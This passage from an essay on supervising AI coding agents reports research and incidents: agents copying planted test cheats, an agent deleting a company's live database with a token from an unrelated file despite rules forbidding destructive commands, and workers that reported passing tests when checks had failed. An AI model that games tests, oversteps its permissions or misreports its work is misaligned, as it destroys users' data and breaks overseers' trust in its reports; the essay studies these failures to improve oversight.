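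These percentages don't predict how often ordinary teams of agents will cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another.

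### Two deleted databases

An agent that can change live systems may do damage before anyone can review its work, as happened in two well-documented cases in 2026, whereas faulty code in a pull request does no harm until somebody merges it.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, describes his own experience of the first in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February, he asked Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services and lists them in a "state file". The same Terraform setup also ran the course platform of DataTalks.Club. Claude advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

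The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer and pointed the agent to them. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed a command that would delete everything the file listed, reasoning that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that seemed logical and let it run.

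The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored the data 24 hours later. The data was lost because the agent switched lists, nobody checked what the command would remove, and the database had no protection against deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but by Grigorev's account that mistake alone produced only duplicates. Grigorev was watching throughout, so having a person present wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

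The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the events of 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which it apparently assumed belonged only to the test environment, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

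The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked. Crane quotes an explanation in which the agent admits to guessing and breaking those rules, but the model wrote it after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The missing safeguards are easier to establish. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the deletion immediately.

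Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens were available but that the company hadn't made the choice clear. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command directly did not. The deletion also made the backups appear gone, and PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered all the data. It now delays every deletion by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

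A sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion as long as the token wasn't inside it. It would have helped Grigorev less, because his project required changes to live services. A project like his is better protected by a block on deletion that the agent can't remove, and by backups that a command deleting the live services can't also delete. Grigorev has since added both and now restores a backup every night to check that it works.

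Newer models may guess less often, but these safeguards, unlike many others, work even when the model guesses wrong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's own judgment. It lists software-enforced limits on an agent's authority among the unsolved problems.

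### Time, checks and decisions

Run length alone explains little of this. When Zeng and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same step, successful and failed attempts lasted about equally long. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each request, so its code deteriorated with the number of changes rather than over many hours of work.

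SWE-Marathon provides the best evidence that something goes wrong within a long run. Agents sometimes repeated exactly the same action many times, in one case 877 times in a row. Claude Code's success rate was 42% among runs with the least repetition and 3% among those with the most. The repetition could be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since an agent that is already stuck may repeat itself. Either way, a harness can watch for repetition and start a fresh session.

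Longer runs mainly give rare mistakes more opportunities. If one tool call in 100,000 were destructive, the 160 calls in the invoice export would have about a 0.16% chance of including one. The 10 million calls that Cursor's agents made in a week would include about 100. Whether any did lasting damage would depend on what the agents could access. Hidden defects and accepted cheats are mostly failures of checking, and a missing check can let them through in the first ten minutes of a run.

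Missing product decisions contribute most to structural decay and to defects that tests cannot catch. For example, an agent may reasonably write a search tool that handles only Python if the tool will never need to search other languages. But someone who knew that other languages were coming could have prevented a rewrite by telling the agent so in one sentence. Refactoring can repair the structure once the new requirement is known, but it takes extra work.

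An independent tester can't settle what nobody has decided, such as whether the invoice export should include deleted invoices.

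## Where a person's attention does most good

When an agent reaches a product decision that nobody has made, it can ask or guess. The third premise of the argument for keeping a person available is that a wrong guess does more harm than stopping to ask. This is true of only some decisions, and a simple calculation can help identify them.

### When to ask and when to guess

An agent should ask when

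*p* × *R* > *I* + *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent would guess wrong, and *R* is the loss from a wrong guess, including any harm it does before somebody notices. *I* is the loss from interrupting a person, and *W* is the loss from waiting for the answer. The formula assumes that the person would answer correctly.

Suppose the agent building the invoice export can't tell whether customers want PDF files or spreadsheets, so *p* is 50%. Correcting a wrong guess takes the developer 15 minutes, an average of 7.5 minutes per guess. During the day, a question might take the developer 5 minutes, one to answer it and four to get back to other work, so the agent should ask. At night, nobody will answer until morning. If the company values the lost night at an hour of the developer's time, asking is equivalent to losing 65 minutes, and the agent should guess.

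Deciding who may export invoices carries a much larger risk. If the agent gives this power to everyone with a login, an employee about to join a competitor could leave with a full list of clients and prices, and nobody could get it back. If the agent has a 5% chance of choosing wrongly, and a mistake would do as much harm as losing 200 hours of work, the expected loss from guessing is 10 hours. The agent should ask even at night, and even if it is 99% sure.

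However, the harm can begin only after release, so if the developer has to approve the change first, the agent can make a choice, carry on, and state that choice at the top of the pull request. If the developer overlooks only one wrong choice in fifty, the expected loss falls to about 13 minutes, less than the time lost by waiting overnight. If the agent leaves the choice unmentioned in the code and the developer overlooks half of such mistakes, the expected loss is about 5 hours. The agent can also pick the option that is easier to undo. For example, it could let only the account owner export invoices, since the company can widen access later without having exposed anyone's records.

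A person's approval before release therefore weakens the third premise considerably. The premise remains strong for actions that take effect during the run, such as deleting records or emailing customers, and fairly strong for choices that much of the later work depends on, such as a database layout.

An agent may also misjudge *p*, because the same misunderstanding that leads to a wrong guess can make the guess look right. Rules set in advance about prices, permissions and deletion reduce this risk if they require the agent to ask no matter how confident it is.

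### Checking early in a run

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, apply similar reasoning to checks during a task. In their model, one mistake spoils every later step. At each checkpoint, the user checks whether the work so far is correct. If it isn't, the user goes back to the last step confirmed as correct, inspects the steps after it until they find the first mistake, and corrects it. The agent then redoes everything from there. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

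The researchers tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents filling shopping carts, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

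The researchers compared times only for tasks in which the agent made a mistake. At the accuracy they assumed, the agent would make no mistakes in about a third of tasks, and extra checks would only slow those down. The tasks also took minutes and didn't involve programming. Still, the result supports checking an agent's work soon after it starts, when a misunderstanding of the goal is likely to show and little work depends on it.

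### How many agents one person can supervise

Questions and checks also limit how many agents one person can use. Suppose each agent works alone for *T* minutes and then needs *h* minutes of a person's time. Each cycle lasts *T* + *h* minutes and takes up *h* minutes of the person's attention, so one person can serve at most

(*T* + *h*)/*h* agents

One person can serve ten agents if each works for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, but only three if each works for 10 minutes before needing the same. If each turn lasts about 45 seconds, the median for Claude Code, a person who takes a minute to reply can serve only one agent.

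The reasoning comes from robotics. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots a person can operate at once to how long each robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, use a robot's tolerance of neglect to calculate the largest team of robots one person can manage.

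Halving *h* helps exactly as much as doubling *T*. If agents work for 10 minutes at a time, a person who needs 2.5 minutes for each one instead of 5 can serve five agents instead of three. The person could also serve five if they still needed 5 minutes but each agent worked for 20. A clear question with the relevant facts attached can therefore help as much as a considerably more capable agent.

The formula gives an upper limit. If the person needs 3 more minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the limits of ten and three fall to six and two. Agents also don't finish at evenly spaced times. If working and answering times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 45 and 5 minutes, each of ten agents waits an average of 10 minutes for attention, and the person is busy 83% of the time. With six agents, the average wait is less than 4 minutes.

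Developers seem to run only a few agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. Eight usually ran three, although one had sent small, separate jobs to 20. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the sessions a burden. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so agents sometimes waited unnoticed.

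The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen and a dashboard that highlighted agents that needed attention. In a test with 16 developers on short tasks, the tool raised the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the number of tasks completed per minute by 63%. It didn't significantly improve the developers' sense of control or how successful they felt at redirecting an agent. The tool helped them find and answer the right agent sooner, but they still had to judge the agent's work.

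### Five ways to spend attention

People can give their limited attention at several points in a run:

| Form of supervision | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | A few dangerous commands | People stop reading the requests |
| Approving a plan | Choices that someone can foresee | Questions also arise during the work |
| Checking at milestones | Mistakes that later steps would build on | The agent may have to wait |
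| Answering a queue of questions | Choices that only a person can make | The agent has to recognise them |
| Reviewing the result | Catching mistakes before release | Large changes are hard to read |

Approving every action is usually the worst use of a person's time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But in a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

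The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own databases would probably be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to support a change to its product. Even so, the decline during a session suggests that a developer who has to approve everything will be least attentive when a long job is nearly done.

Interviews with developers show that they put in their effort before and after the agent runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent, planned with it, divided the work into small tasks and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers,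 then studied discussions on Reddit, and also found that developers concentrate on planning. To save effort later, developers hand some checking to other agents and turn advice they keep repeating into reusable instructions.

Developers' reviews of an agent's finished work are often less thorough than they sound. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. These shortcuts may be reasonable for the small tasks these developers delegated, but they would be much riskier after an overnight run, when there is more to read and a mistake has had more time to affect later work.

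Milestone checks are a popular compromise. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something was risky or unexpected. The sample was small, and stated preferences don't show which arrangement produces better software.

Hedwig, a coding tool, learns from a developer's past approvals when to stop and ask. In a demonstration with 11 file changes, it stopped for all four that an AI judge thought a cautious developer would want to see, plus two others. Claude Code, given that developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped for only two of the four. For a more permissive developer, Hedwig stopped four times, although the judge thought it didn't need to stop at all. This was a single test with invented developers. If people approve requests without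 reading them, a tool like this will wrongly treat each approval as a reason to ask less often.

### Losing track of the code

People also review code to understand it, which a second agent can't do for them. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of the code, nearly as many as the 13 who worried about subtle bugs. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the program.

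*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their comprehension of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when the same people had to extend the program without the agent. Reduced comprehension matters less if an agent will also make the next change, but a developer who doesn't understand the program will find it harder to answer the agent's questions or to notice when it should have asked one.

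Ferris and Bonilla's own case study shows what someone can control without reading the code. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used Claude agents to build and run a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and other work for a healthcare practice. The operator approved the approach to each feature before the agents built it, tried the finished feature in a private copy of the platform, and authorised each release. The agents couldn't reach live data, and a separate agent that hadn't seen the development conversation reviewed every change.

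Trying out a feature worked well for pages and procedures that the operator could see, but hidden functions caused the worst problems. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and one report left missing checks out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

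The operator stopped trusting tests just because they passed, and recreated old faults to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside sets of security guidance and found that they covered 69 of 84 items, though this doesn't show that the platform was secure. The study relies on two interviews and six months of records from one project, and it can't show whether reading the code would have prevented more faults. But it suggests that someone who relies on automatic checks should spend some of the time saved on testing those checks, for instance by restoring a backup.

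### Eight repositories and a questions file

A software developer's personal projects provide a detailed example of the questions queue. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts an orchestrator five times a day. The orchestrator looks after eight repositories, each of which holds the code and history of one or more projects. It always takes tasks in the same order:

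1. Repair any repository whose main copy is failing its checks.
2. Fix open pull requests that are failing their checks.
3. Respond to Holloran's review comments.
4. Work on open issues, starting with the highest priority.
5. Turn ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

Each task goes to a worker agent with a fresh copy of the code. The worker runs the project's checks, then sends its changes to an independent reviewer that can't see its reasoning. The worker fixes what the reviewer finds and repeats the process until the reviewer reports no issues. The agents use an account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them, so nothing reaches the main copy without Holloran's approval.

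The system asks for Holloran's review only when every check has passed. Each pull request lists the checks, the number of review rounds, and any findings the worker chose not to act on. Holloran reads those findings first. When a task depends on a decision that is Holloran's to make, the orchestrator writes a numbered question in a file and marks the task as blocked.

The file greatly reduces both *I* and *W*, because Holloran can answer several questions at a convenient time and the orchestrator can do other work in the meantime. Once Holloran answers, the next run starts within about five hours. The agents can therefore reasonably ask about decisions that would never justify waking someone up. This works partly because the eight repositories supply plenty of unrelated tasks. An agent with a single long job might have nothing else to do while it waits for an answer.

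One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that means three hours, each pull request received about five minutes on average. That may be plenty for a routine library update but is very little for a new feature, and Holloran doesn't say how many of each there were. The post also doesn't include acceptance rates for other runs or the number of merged changes that later needed repair.

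All this comes from one person, Holloran, who built the system and uses it. Holloran mentions several problems, including workers that reported passing tests when the project's automatic checks had failed, and access credentials that leaked into transcripts. Holloran also owns the projects and can settle a product question alone. At the invoicing company, the same question might need answers from sales, support and a lawyer, which would take much longer than five hours.

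### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Some teams require much less human attention. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. People decided what to build and checked whether it worked, but they didn't have to review pull requests. Single runs often lasted more than six hours while the engineers slept. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce work much faster than people can attend to it.

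The ask-or-guess rule supports this approach whenever checks catch a mistake quickly and an agent can fix it. The correction then takes almost none of a person's time, so even a guess that is often wrong can be better than a question. Reading the code would also have taken each OpenAI engineer between one and two hours a day, not counting code that agents later replaced. The million lines came from about 1,500 pull requests, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or roughly 2,300 lines. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 20 to 40 lines a minute, which Long and colleagues cite.

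Corrections sometimes took a lot of time, however, and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards down as rules and had agents regularly find and repair violations. Lopopolo says that merging so freely would be irresponsible where agents produce less work, and that nobody yet knows how well such a code base will remain coherent over several years. The product's users were mainly OpenAI employees, so a mistake was more likely to inconvenience colleagues than to drive away customers.

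The team's switch from cleaning up to writing rules is an example of what Morris calls working "on the loop". People change the harness so that the agent produces something better next time, instead of correcting each unsatisfactory result. A question is also more worth asking when its answer can be reused. Suppose a wrong guess about how to display dates takes up an average of one minute of a person's time and a question takes up five. The agent should guess if the choice will come up once, but if it will come up twenty times, the agent should ask once and record the answer.
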